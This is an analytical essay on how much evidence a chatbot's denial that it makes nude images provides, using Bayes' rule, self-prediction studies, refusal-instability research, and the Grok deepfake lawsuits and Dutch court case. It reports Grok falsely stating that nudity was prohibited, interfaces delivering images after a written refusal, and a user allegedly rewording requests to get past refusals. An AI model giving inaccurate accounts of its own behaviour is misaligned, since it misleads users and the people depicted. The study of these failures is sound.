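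Developers probably train models much harder to decline nudes than to decline impossible edits. But Shi and colleagues also found a problem that would affect both kinds of refusal, which is that some of the models' interfaces always produced an image, even after the model had refused in writing. A model in such a product could correctly predict that it would refuse a request for a nude, write the refusal, and still deliver the picture.

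## How much a denial should change a reader's belief

A chatbot that is sometimes wrong about itself can still be worth asking, just as weather forecasts are useful even though they are often wrong. The value of a denial depends on how much more often chatbots give it when it is true than when it is false.

### Bayes' rule, with an invented example

The likelihood ratio expresses that comparison as a number. For a denial it is

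likelihood ratio = P(denial if the product never makes nude images) / P(denial if it does make them)

where P means probability. If the ratio is 1, the denial is equally likely either way and should change nothing. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a new belief. It uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

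odds after the denial = odds before the denial × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented figures, that chatbots that never make nude images deny making them 95% of the time, and chatbots that do make them deny it 90% of the time. A denial then multiplies the odds that a chatbot never makes them by 95/90, or about 1.06. A reader who was 50% sure (odds of 1) would become about 51% sure (odds of 1.06).

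Counting gives the same result. Of 100 chatbots that never make nude images, 95 would deny making them, and of 100 that do, 90 would also deny it. So 95 of the 185 denials, or 51%, would be true.

A denial can be weak evidence even when it is very probably true. If 900 out of 1,000 chatbots never made nude images and the rates of denial were the same, 855 of the 945 denials would be true, or about 90.5%. But a reader who knew that 900 of the 1,000 never made them would have been 90% sure before asking.

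In this example, a chatbot's failure to deny making nudes is more informative than a denial. Only 5% of chatbots that never make nudes would fail to deny it, compared with 10% of those that do, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and a 50% belief that the chatbot never makes them falls to 33%.

Asking repeatedly doesn't help much. If ten denials were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be about 1.7 (roughly 1.06 to the tenth power), which would raise a 50% belief that the denial is true to 63%. But the answers all come from the same training, so the tenth denial is mostly further evidence that this chatbot tends to give that answer.

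Nobody seems to have measured these two rates for real image chatbots. That would require asking many chatbots and then testing what each one produces. The case that the ratio is low rests on a general argument and on research about text.

### The argument that a denial is weak evidence

A chatbot would probably deny making nude images whether or not it made them. The likelihood ratio for a denial is therefore probably close to 1, and a denial should barely change a reader's belief. Developers train chatbots to sound careful, and much of what chatbots learn about themselves comes from writing about other chatbots that decline such requests. Grok is only one example, but it posted on 2 January that nudity was "strictly prohibited", although its operator had offered a mode with partial nudity since the summer.

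The best objection is that the same training can produce both a chatbot's refusals and its description of them, so the two may agree. A company that sells an adult mode, for example, has a commercial reason to let its chatbot mention it. If only 30% of the chatbots that make nudes denied it, instead of 90%, the likelihood ratio would be about 3.2, and a denial would raise a reader's belief that the chatbot never makes them from 50% to 76%.

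Another premise is that the language model can't see the whole product, including the filters, the operator's logs and what the generator draws for other users. Its denial could still be reliable if the operator described the product in the system prompt and something ensured that the images followed the operator's rule. A shop assistant can reliably say that the shop doesn't sell alcohol without checking every shelf, because they know what the shop orders and the shelves hold only what someone put there. An image generator, however, can add nudity that neither the operator nor the user requested.

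A chatbot also gets little correction when it is wrong. An employee who misinformed customers would learn from their complaints, but a model's weights don't change between conversations. Operators do respond to public embarrassment, as xAI did in 2025 when it changed Grok's instructions after people mocked its answers, so a famous false denial may not last long. But when people make nude images privately on an app, the public may never learn that the chatbot's denial was false. Operators probably also have more reason to correct a false admission of making nudes than a false denial, which would push the chatbot further towards denying it whether or not the denial is true.

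A chatbot's limited view of the product and the lack of correction suggest, but don't prove, that it would give the same denial whether or not it produced nude images. Even if a model never saw the images and was never corrected, its denials could still be informative if its training had happened to link them to its behaviour.

### What the refusal study implies

Gondil's experiment, which compared models' predicted refusals with what they did in fresh sessions, allows a partial test of whether refusals and descriptions agree. When a model predicts that it will refuse a request, the likelihood ratio is its hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that is about 90% divided by 2.5%, or 36. These are the ratios implied by Gondil's figures:

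| Model | Likelihood ratio of "I would refuse this" | A belief of 50% rises to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 82% |
| GPT-5.2, on requests it refused in a minority of wordings | about 1.5 | 60% |

The first four ratios are far higher than 1.06, so the objection is right about single text requests. A model's predictions about its own behavior can be accurate enough to be useful.

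The exact ratios are less certain. Sonnet 4.5's ratio is based on fewer than 20 false alarms, and it would fall to about 23 if the false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 2.5%. Llama's might be closer to 3, because its figures are inconsistent.

The last row covers the requests on which GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most with the wording. Its sensitivity, d′, was only 0.51 on these requests. Gondil doesn't report GPT-5.2's bias for them, so the ratio of 1.5 assumes no bias. Its accuracy of 66% suggests that it leaned towards predicting compliance, which would make the ratio about 1.9. Even that ratio is weak evidence, and users would most want a good prediction for these requests.

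The ratio of 36 also applies to someone who hasn't seen the request. A reader who can see that a request is clearly harmful will already expect a refusal, so the prediction adds little.

The reader's starting belief also matters. Sonnet 4 seems to have refused only 0.3% of Gondil's borderline requests. If a reader starts from that figure, a ratio of 11 raises the probability of a refusal to only about 3%.

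### Why "never" is less informative than a prediction

A model that is shown a request before predicting its response will predict a refusal for some requests and not for others. The claim "I never produce nude images" isn't about a particular request, and a model may generate it whether or not it produces such images.

An answer that never varies has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change a reader's belief. In an example from Blandfort and Pawar, Llama 3.3 70B estimated how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user in each of a range of academic subjects. It answered 0% for every subject, so its answers could not show how the subjects differed. Its real rates did differ, and the average rates of other models predicted those differences moderately well, with a correlation of 0.37.

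Mittal's results for absolute rules are similar. Some models that claimed to refuse everything in a category did so, while others refused nothing. DeepSeek kept its absolute rules 26% of the time, compared with 12% for rules with named exceptions, so its claims of "no exceptions" were slightly informative. The other three models showed no significant difference. Consistency was relatively high for sexual violence and child exploitation, but no category had a perfect record across the four models once Mittal included reworded requests. A nude painting is much less clear-cut than sexual violence or child exploitation.

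"Never" also has a problem of its own, which is that it is hard to distinguish from "almost never". Consider three invented products. A has strict rules and has never made a nude image. B has the same rules and training, but its filters let a few through. C has an adult mode. A and B would each deny making nudes 95% of the time, because they learned to describe themselves from the same examples, and C might do so 60% of the time. A reader who thought the three equally likely would change their beliefs as follows after a denial:

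| Product | Before the denial | After the denial |
|---|---|---|
| A, strict and never makes nudes | 33% | 38% |
| B, strict but sometimes fails | 33% | 38% |
| C, has an adult mode | 33% | 24% |

The denial is modest evidence that the product doesn't have an adult mode, but it is no evidence for A over B. A reader can therefore learn a little from it about whether the product is meant to make nudes, but almost nothing about whether it ever does.

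A user might learn more by asking the model which of two requests is more likely to produce a nude image. When Blandfort and Pawar had models choose which of two situations was more likely to lead to a behaviour, the answers had an average correlation of 0.22 with what the models did, compared with 0.04 when the models estimated a rate directly. The comparison may help because the model doesn't have to state an incriminating number. The answer would only rank the two requests, though, so both could still produce nudes quite often.

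### When the chatbot admits it

People tend to trust admissions because admitting something usually harms the speaker. A chatbot is not harmed in this way, but its admissions can still be informative if it rarely makes them when they are false.

Gondil's figures show this for single requests. When Sonnet 4 predicted that it would comply, the ratio was about 60 to 1 in favour of compliance, much stronger than the 11 to 1 for its predicted refusals. For Llama it was over 100 to 1. Both models predicted refusal too often, so a prediction of compliance went against their bias. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 leaned slightly towards predicting compliance, and their predictions of compliance were weaker evidence than their predictions of refusal, with ratios of only about 10 to 1 and 6 to 1. Whether an admission counts for more than a denial therefore depends on which answer the model tends to give too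 often.

A leading question can remove most of this information. Suppose every chatbot in the first invented example either denies making nudes or admits to it. A neutral question then gets an admission from 10% of the chatbots that make them and 5% of those that don't, a ratio of 2 to 1. Now suppose the user instead asks, "Why did you make a nude picture of my neighbour?" and the rates rise to 65% and 60%. The ratio falls to about 1.08 to 1.

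Because a user had asked Grok to apologize, its apology is not much evidence of what it had done. Its statement the next day that there had been "isolated cases" is somewhat better evidence, since the user who prompted it had only asked whether Grok made such pictures. The screenshots that reporters saw are much stronger evidence than anything Grok said.

An admission can also include details that someone can check, such as a link to the image, so that the reader no longer has to rely on the chatbot's word. A denial can't include such a link, because there is no single image to link to.

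### Published policies

A published policy is usually weak evidence of what the product does, because most operators would publish a ban on non-consensual nude images whether or not their filters worked. A policy that forbids all nude images might be more informative, since an operator that sells an adult mode would have little reason to publish one.

The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in March against xAI and its sister companies, alleges that X and xAI told consumers they prohibited nonconsensual sexualised images of real people, and that this was false or misleading because Grok itself was making such images. The complaint calls the rules "deceptive misrepresentations".

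This allegation infers what a company's product does from what the company forbids. xAI had more control over whether its rule was followed than a city has over its speed limit, because xAI ran the program that made the images, while a city doesn't drive the cars. A consumer could therefore reasonably take a company's rule against certain images as a sign that the company had tried to stop its product from making them, but not as evidence that the product never does.

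### Operators' assurances, and the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

An operator's assurance about its product could be much better evidence than the chatbot's denial. The operator has the logs, knows what its filters block, and may have to pay if it misleads customers. It also has a financial interest in reassuring people, so the exact wording of its assurance matters.

Virginia and Oregon separately sued SpaceXSI and related Musk companies over such assurances on 23 November 2026. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent sexualised images of people who hadn't consented. Both states are suing under consumer protection laws, so the companies' public statements are a central issue.

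Virginia says the companies falsely claimed to have implemented and enforced safeguards, according to the Associated Press report *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). The state also alleges that X made "false, deceptive or misleading" statements in January about stopping Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes, since users could still make such images on the separate app and website. X's announcement referred to the Grok account on X, so the dispute may partly depend on what consumers thought the announcement covered.

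According to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*, the complaint cites written promises of "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and Musk's "Literally zero" post. Neither is a measure of how often Grok makes such images. "Zero tolerance" describes how a company says it will respond to violations, and Musk's post was about the images he knew of. Reading either as "Grok never does this" goes beyond the wording, though the companies may still have encouraged that impression.

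SpaceXSI replied that such material "has no place on X or in Grok", that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool, and that it takes action against users who try to break its safeguards. Gantert (2026), in *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*, adds that the company claims automated screening reviews every prompt before the tool generates an image, and every image it produces.

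That claim is more specific than "zero tolerance", and the company's records could confirm it. But it only describes Grok's screening process, which could cover every image and still miss some. OpenAI's safeguards also check requests and finished images, and they still let some forbidden images through in OpenAI's own hard test.

No court has ruled on the allegations, and the Richmond court had not scheduled a first hearing when the suits were filed. Rankin notes that both suits draw heavily on investigations by news outlets, so they provide less new evidence about Grok than their number might suggest. A reader who has already accounted for the outlets' findings shouldn't count them again because an attorney general repeated them.

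The lawsuits may still affect how much a reader should believe future assurances. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. If false statements become expensive, fewer companies will risk making them, and the likelihood ratio of an assurance should rise. But companies might make their statements vaguer instead. A count of the nude images found in a random sample of logged outputs, confirmed by an outside auditor, would be far more useful than another promise of zero tolerance.

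### Whether a denial counts as testimony

Philosophers call it testimony when people learn something by being told it. They disagree about why someone's word is a reason to believe something, and the main positions have different implications for chatbots.

The philosopher Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the listener a different kind of reason to believe it than a photograph or a footprint would. A chatbot doesn't seem able to take this responsibility, since nobody can hold it accountable or penalize it for a false statement. On Moran's account, its denial is probably more like an instrument reading, whose value depends entirely on how well the instrument's readings match the facts.

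Jennifer Lackey gives less importance to the speaker's state of mind. In *Learning from Words* (2008), she describes a teacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Her pupils can learn about evolution from her because her statements are reliable. By this standard, a chatbot's denial could give users knowledge if the process behind it were reliable enough, and it would matter little whether the chatbot believes anything.

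The comparison with the teacher is a little generous to chatbots. The teacher is reliable because she follows good textbooks, which other people have checked against the evidence. A chatbot's denial may follow examples its developer wrote before anyone had seen what images the product would make. If the developer regularly tested the product and updated the examples to match the results, the denial would be more like the teacher's lesson.

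Moran's account allows a different solution, because an operator can take responsibility even if its chatbot can't. An operator could announce that it takes responsibility for what its chatbot tells users about the product. It would then be vouching for the chatbot's denial, and would have a much stronger reason to make sure the denial was true.

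## What a single refusal or a single image shows

Someone who doesn't want to rely on the chatbot's or the operator's word can test the claim "I never produce nude images" by asking for one. If the chatbot produces a nude image, the claim is false, but it could easily be false even if the chatbot refuses.

The difference comes from the word "never", which covers every request. One nude image is enough to refute it, as long as the product really made the image and the image counts as nude under the agreed definition. A refusal fits both a product that never makes nudes and one that makes them occasionally. The first would refuse with a probability of 1. The second would refuse with a probability of 1 − p, where p is the share of such requests that end in a nude. (A block or a harmless picture counts in the same way here, since the user gets no nude.) The likelihood ratio of one refusal is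 therefore

1 / (1 − p)

One refusal is decent evidence that a product doesn't hand out nudes freely, but almost no evidence that it never makes them. If the alternative is a product that delivers a nude for half of such requests, the likelihood ratio is 2, and one refusal raises a 50% belief in "never" to 67%. If the alternative delivers one in 1,000 times, the ratio is 1.001 and the belief stays at about 50%.

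A single refusal or a single nude image doesn't establish how often a chatbot produces nudes. If the first and only attempt produces one, a rate below 5% is hard to believe, because at that rate a first attempt would succeed less than 5% of the time. But if someone made 1,000 attempts and got one nude, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 1 in 20,000. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the image alone, so a person who posts it without mentioning the failed attempts disproves "never" but tells them almost nothing about the rate.

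### How much a run of refusals rules out

Refusals do add up, because the chance that n requests produce no nude, (1 − p)^n, shrinks as n grows. A tester doesn't know p, but can work out how large it could be before a run of n requests with no nude became surprising. The usual convention is to call a result surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. The largest p that isn't ruled out then satisfies

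(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

There is a shortcut for large n. Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

| Requests, none producing a nude | Upper bound on the rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
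|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Meaningless (300%) |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After one refusal, then, the rate could be anything up to 95%. A product that granted nine out of ten such requests would still refuse a user's first request 10% of the time.

The bound means that if the true rate were above it, a run this clean would happen less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies below it, because that probability also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

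Sending 300 requests would be a lot of work for one person and could still fail to reveal a failure rate that matters. If a product delivers a nude for 1 in 1,000 requests, the chance that 300 requests produce none is 0.999^300, or about 74%. But Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, points out that the expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the number of requests. At this rate, a million such requests would produce 1,000 nude images on average.

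The 300 clean results give some evidence for "never" over "1 in 1,000". They multiply the odds by about 1.35, which raises a 50% belief in "never" to 57%. Bringing the upper bound down to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean results.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the requests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of a nude in the next. Three hundred requests in the same conversation would break this assumption, because the first refusal would stay in the model's context and the model would probably repeat it. An operator might also restrict an account after several attempts. Broadwater calls independence a practical approximation and notes that repeated answers may be correlated through, for example, shared model state or rate limits. If they are, the tester has less information than the number of requests suggests, and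 the true upper bound is higher than the formula gives.

The test requests also need to be representative of the ones the claim is about, because repeating one request only measures how consistently the product handles that request. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of the ways people word a request always produce a nude and the other 95% never do. A tester who picked one wording at random and sent it 300 times would have a 95% chance of seeing no nudes. The formula would then give an upper bound of 1%, even though the true rate across wordings was 5%. A tester who used 300 different wordings drawn from the same mix would almost certainly get at least one nude.

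One conversation can't do either. It has one wording, one account, one place and one date, and the model draws its words at random.

### Why the next conversation could go differently

Random variation alone can change whether a model refuses a request. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful text requests, running each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every answer as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different labels in different runs.

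Many of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests whose labels changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The lower figure is more relevant to a claim of "never", although a partial answer to an image request could also be a problem.

Even with the temperature set to zero, which should remove the randomness, between 5% and 12% of the requests got different labels across runs. This was partly because the labelling model sometimes gave different labels to identical answers. The models' answers also varied, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text in all five zero-temperature runs for 73% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%.

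Larsen also found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. That makes a single run useful evidence of what the model usually does, but much weaker evidence of what it never does, because a request that the model refused 17 times and granted three times has a majority label of "refuse".

The variation was concentrated in certain subjects. Llama's answers were unstable for 89% of the copyright requests but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models' answers vary when it is unclear what counts as harmful. Requests for a nude of an imaginary adult may be more like the copyright requests, since operators disagree about whether to allow them. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with an image generator, though, and Larsen notes that larger models may be more stable.

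Broadwater compared short and long tests of four models, including GPT-4o, using about 90 prompts on safety and security. With three tries per prompt at a temperature of zero, several models had no failures on a large majority of the prompts. With 100 tries, every model had fewer prompts without failures. A longer test can only find more failures, so this drop isn't surprising, but failures also appeared in whole categories of risk that had looked safe.

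Broadwater's failure rates include gibberish, so they shouldn't be read as rates of harmful answers. Gibberish made up about 6% of the answers from one model, GPT-OSS-20B. Broadwater also found that estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 tries per prompt. That may be enough when failures are fairly common, but if a model fails 1 time in 1,000, 50 tries would show no failures about 95% of the time.

Chance can affect even a whole benchmark's score. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) ran the same safety benchmark five times on the same model, and the scores varied enough that a researcher might draw different conclusions from different runs.

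The effect of wording is less clear. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied how often 16 open models refused harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text was. The choice of model mattered most, then the task, then whose point of view the prompt asked the model to take (for example, a Muslim person's). Paraphrasing the prompt mattered least, which is some evidence that slightly different wording doesn't usually change the outcome.

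But some models showed large effects that don't show up in the averages. Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the offensiveness prompts when they were open-ended. Its average over all three answer formats was 17%, so nearly all its refusals came from the open-ended format. The tasks were also harmless, and rewording may matter more for requests that a model has learned to refuse. Mittal's models, for instance, refused far fewer harmful requests when the test collections had reworded them.

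xAI has itself described a mixture of refusals and images from one user. In July 2026 it sued a man whom it accuses of using Grok to make sexual deepfakes of real people. PCWPlus' *Beperelte egyik felhasználóját az xAI a Grokkal készített deepfake-ek miatt* reports that, according to the complaint, Grok refused him several times and he tried again with reworded requests. These are unproven allegations. If they are accurate, someone who had seen only the refusals would have got a badly misleading impression of what the product did for the same user.

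Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect the response, as Jordan found for text requests, but there seems to be no comparable measurement for images. A user who asks for a nude after an hour of discussing Renaissance painting may get a different result from one who opens with the request, and it isn't obvious which user is more likely to get the image.

The remaining differences come from the operator's decisions, which are unusually well documented for Grok. A Dutch judgment, Amsterdam District Court (2026), dates several of them to January 2026. xAI's lawyers said the company strengthened its safeguards concerning minors around 4 January. Around 9 January, xAI limited image generation to paying users. X began blocking revealing clothing on 14 January, and by 20 January xAI had added further restrictions on images of real people. If Grok refused a free user's request on 10 January,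 the reason might simply have been the account type. A paying user who got a refusal on 21 January couldn't infer much about what Grok would have done three weeks earlier.

Country and entry point also matter, because Grok's restrictions have varied with both. But nobody seems to have published a test that changed only the country or only the account type.

An image's date also limits what it can show. A nude that Grok made on 1 January permanently refutes "Grok has never made a nude image", but not "Grok doesn't make nude images" as a description of the product in March, because the operator may have changed the product by then. Refuting that claim requires an image from March. A Dutch foundation went to court with one such piece of evidence.

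### Offlimits v. X.AI

On 4 February 2026, Offlimits, a Dutch expertise centre that works against online sexual abuse, demanded that xAI and two X companies stop Grok from generating and distributing child abuse material and undressed images of real people without their consent. After getting no reply, it served a summons on 24 February in summary proceedings, a fast procedure in which a Dutch judge can issue provisional orders if a claim is sufficiently plausible.

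The companies' lawyers then replied that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok's current image functions allowed users to generate either kind of material. They named the Grok feature inside X, the chatbot on Grok's website and the @grok account as entry points. They also described the January safeguards and said these remained in place.

This assurance came from the operator and was written for a court case, so it deserved more weight than a chatbot's denial. It was also narrower than "I never produce nude images", since it covered nonconsensual intimate images of real people but not nudes of imaginary adults.

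The two sides met on 9 March. Offlimits said that its own tests still produced such material, and the lawyers complained in a letter that day that it had given no details they could check. After the meeting, Offlimits used Grok again that same day to generate a video from a photograph of a real person, and it submitted screenshots of the video. Offlimits sent its examples to the companies on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

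The judgment gives two different dates for the denial. Its account of the facts quotes the denial from a letter of 6 March, and the lawyers' letter of 9 March refers back to "our letter of 6 March 2026". But in its reasoning the court writes that Offlimits was able to make the video on the day of the denial, which would be 9 March. The first letter's date is clearly 6 March, and the court may have confused it with the second letter. The mistake makes little difference to the argument. The lawyers had described Grok's current functions and written that the safeguards were still in place, and the companies kept to their position at the hearing, so a video made three days after the letter still contradicted it.

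News reports also disagree about what the video showed. Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI's Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images* quotes the court's website as describing "a video of a nude person", while The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026) refers to "an undressed individual". The difference seems to come from translation. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechter verbiedt uitkleedbeelden op AI-chatbot Grok en X* reports that the court's Dutch notice used the word "uitkleedvideo" (a video of someone undressing). In its judgment (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026), the court described the video as placing the person "in een geseksualiseerde context" (a sexualised context), but did not find that it contained nudity.

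The video is therefore a good counterexample to the companies' denial, at least if an undressing video counts as intimate imagery, but the judgment doesn't establish that it disproves the claim "Grok never produces nude images". Other evidence in the case may disprove that claim. IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non-consensual nudes* reports that Offlimits demonstrated in court how Grok could generate topless images of women from clothed photographs. The judgment's reasoning doesn't mention these images, so they don't have the same standing as the video.

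#### "Impossible", but without a guarantee

Before turning to the video, the court held that two of the companies' arguments were inconsistent. The companies had argued that the safeguards of 4 January made it impossible for Grok to respond to requests for child abuse material, but also that it was technically impossible to guarantee 100% compliance.

The second argument also appears outside the judgment, in NL Times' *Impossible to 100% prevent abuse, Grok lawyers say in Dutch case* and Metro's *Rechter verbiedt uitkleedfunctie in chatbot Grok* (2026). According to Metro, Grok's lawyers told the court that some users would always get around security measures.

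A more charitable reading is that "impossible" described what the safeguards were designed to do, and "no guarantee" described how well any safeguard works in practice. Engineers might well make both statements about the same filter. But the lawyers had used "impossible" to answer a claim about what Grok actually produced. Only "no guarantee" is relevant to that claim, and it means nobody can promise that Grok never produces nude images.

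The court also asked why the January measures applied to the Grok feature in X and to the website but apparently not to the standalone app. The lawyers' letter had left the app out too. A reader could easily have missed the omission and assumed the denial covered all of Grok.

#### Why the companies' own test didn't help them

The companies had repeated Offlimits' prompts, and the Grok feature in X had refused them. The court held that this was not enough to remove its doubts.

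This conclusion was also statistically reasonable. The judgment doesn't report how many times the companies repeated each prompt, but even ten refusals in a row would not have ruled out a prompt succeeding up to 26% of the time, and the result would have applied only to the feature they tested. The judgment also says that Offlimits made the video "on Grok" but doesn't specify the entry point. The different results could therefore have come from a different entry point, a different account, a change that xAI made after 9 March, or chance, none of which would mean that Offlimits' video was not genuine.

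The companies had also not tested prompts that specified an age under 18, because such prompts are prohibited. That is a good reason not to test them, but the court found the lack of testing inconsistent with the companies' categorical claim that prompts could not produce child abuse material, since they had not tried the most obvious ones.

Offlimits had also submitted generated images of a fictional person whose age was in dispute. The court did not decide the images' legal status and found only that they also raised doubt about whether the safeguards worked.

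The court did not estimate how often Grok made illegal images, because it only had to decide whether there was justified doubt about the companies' categorical claim. One video that the companies hadn't disputed was enough to establish that doubt. If they had claimed instead that Grok produced such images in fewer than one in 100,000 attempts, the same video would have been much weaker evidence against them.

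#### The order

On 26 March the judge granted almost everything Offlimits had asked for. The order forbids xAI to generate or distribute sexual images of people living in the Netherlands using functions that partly or wholly undress them without their explicit consent. It also forbids xAI to make or distribute child abuse material in the Netherlands, and requires the company to explain in writing how it has complied. Because the order covers partial undressing, xAI can't comply just by blocking nude images.

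X's Irish company, which runs the network in Europe, may not offer Grok on X while Grok breaks either ban. The order against X's American company covers only the first ban, because the court found it had no jurisdiction over what that company did outside the Netherlands with images of fictional people.

Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 a day for breaking the order, up to €10 million. The companies had argued that users made the images. The court replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent illegal images, whether or not it is liable for them. It added that the companies would never have to pay if they had made such images impossible, as they claimed.

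According to Metro, the judge did not grant a worldwide ban. Offlimits (2026) argues that the order has worldwide effect anyway, because Grok doesn't check where the people in the pictures live and so can't exclude only Dutch residents. That may be right as a matter of engineering, but the order mentions only people living in the Netherlands.

The judgment is provisional and took effect immediately. Welingelichte Kringen's *Verbod op uitkleedfunctie Grok is baanbrekend, zegt Offlimits* reports that the director of Offlimits was "100 percent" certain of an appeal. No appeal seems to have been reported, but the companies could have filed one without press coverage.

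### What a single example needs to document

In their letter of 9 March, the companies' lawyers asked Offlimits for five things: details of the account, the tool that generated the material, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. The director of Offlimits objected when the companies made a similar request at the hearing. He argued that a company should look for risks before it releases a product, instead of asking its critics to find them, and that adjusting for particular prompts wouldn't solve the problem. He has a point about who should do the testing. But the lawyers' list is a sensible one for anyone who wants a single image to count as evidence, because each item rules out a different explanation:

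- **The date and time**, with the time zone. The operator may have changed the product since, and the image refutes a present-tense claim only for the version that made it.
- **The account and entry point.** The record should include whether the account was free or paid, whether an adult setting was on, which app or website the person used, and in which country.
- **The full exchange**, from the first message to the image, including anything the person uploaded. An excerpt can hide an earlier turn that changed the result, and without the request nobody can tell whether the user asked for nudity or the generator added it.
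- **The original file**, as the product delivered it. A screenshot is easy to fake or crop, and it loses any information that the product stored in the file.

The list should also include the number of attempts. The image can refute "never" without it, but readers need it to judge how often the product makes nudes.

Offlimits submitted only screenshots of its video, and they were enough because the companies didn't dispute that Grok had made it. If an operator did dispute an image's origin, the user would need more evidence. The best confirmation would come from the operator's logs, which could show whether the user's account received the file at the time in question. Outsiders can't see those logs, but a user's precise record makes it much harder for the operator to answer that it couldn't find the image.

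A full record need not be public. A nude image of a real person can harm that person again each time someone shares it, so the file should go only to someone who needs to verify it. But if an image appears to show a minor, keeping or sending a copy can itself be a crime.

Anyone relying on a refusal needs the same documentation. The court might have given the companies' repeat test more weight if it had known which accounts they used, on what dates, and how many times they sent each prompt. A screenshot of a chatbot declining one request, with no date or account details, doesn't show which version of the product refused.

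## How to test the claim under controlled conditions

In a controlled test, testers send repeated requests under fixed, recorded conditions and score the results by rules they set in advance. Reuters did something close to this with Grok in January 2026, although its reporters were looking for sexualised images, not nude ones.

### The Reuters test

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, describes how nine reporters in the US and the UK tested Grok after X announced its new restrictions. According to the full text carried by NDTV, the six men and three women uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and often added an invented story in which that person had not consented. They did this in two rounds:

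| Round | Requests | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. Warnings therefore often failed to stop Grok, but we can't tell whether they had any effect, because Reuters doesn't say how many of the declined requests also contained warnings.

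The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all declined to produce any images. This is probably the most informative part of the test because it shows that other companies' products could refuse requests that Grok mostly granted. But the rivals may have refused because of the stated lack of consent. NPR had found that image tools from Google and OpenAI could also edit images to show people in bikinis.

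The reporters didn't request full nudity, and Grok didn't produce any. "I never produce nude images" could therefore have been true throughout the test, even though Grok made sexualised images in response to 74 of the 98 requests. If the requests were independent, the 3/n rule would put an upper bound of about 3% on how often requests like these led to unrequested full nudity. The test doesn't show how Grok would have responded to a request for a nude. The reporters also didn't ask Grok what it would do, so there is no self-report to compare with its behaviour.

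### Whether Grok changed between the rounds

Grok's rate fell from 82% to 67%, a difference of about 14 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard way to work out how much of such a difference could be chance. The first step is to calculate its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if someone repeated both rounds:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

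Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of requests. For the Reuters rounds this is

SE = √[(0.818 × 0.182)/55 + (0.674 × 0.326)/43] ≈ 0.088

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about −3 to +32 points. A negative number would mean Grok had become more willing. The interval includes zero, so we can't conclude from the counts alone that anything changed. If the true rate had stayed the same, a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, would occur about 10% of the time.

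Reuters likewise wrote that it couldn't determine whether the lower rate reflected changes to the model, changes in policy or randomness. But the interval is also consistent with a fall of 30 points, so we can't conclude that Grok stayed the same. A real fall is fairly plausible, because xAI's lawyers later stated in the Dutch case that the company had added further restrictions on images of real people by 20 January, between the two rounds. The company also had some warning, because Reuters first asked it for comment five days before the second round.

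*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals of this kind with fewer than a few hundred data points. Switching to Newcombe's method, which statisticians use for smaller samples, makes little difference here. It gives an interval of about −3 to +31.

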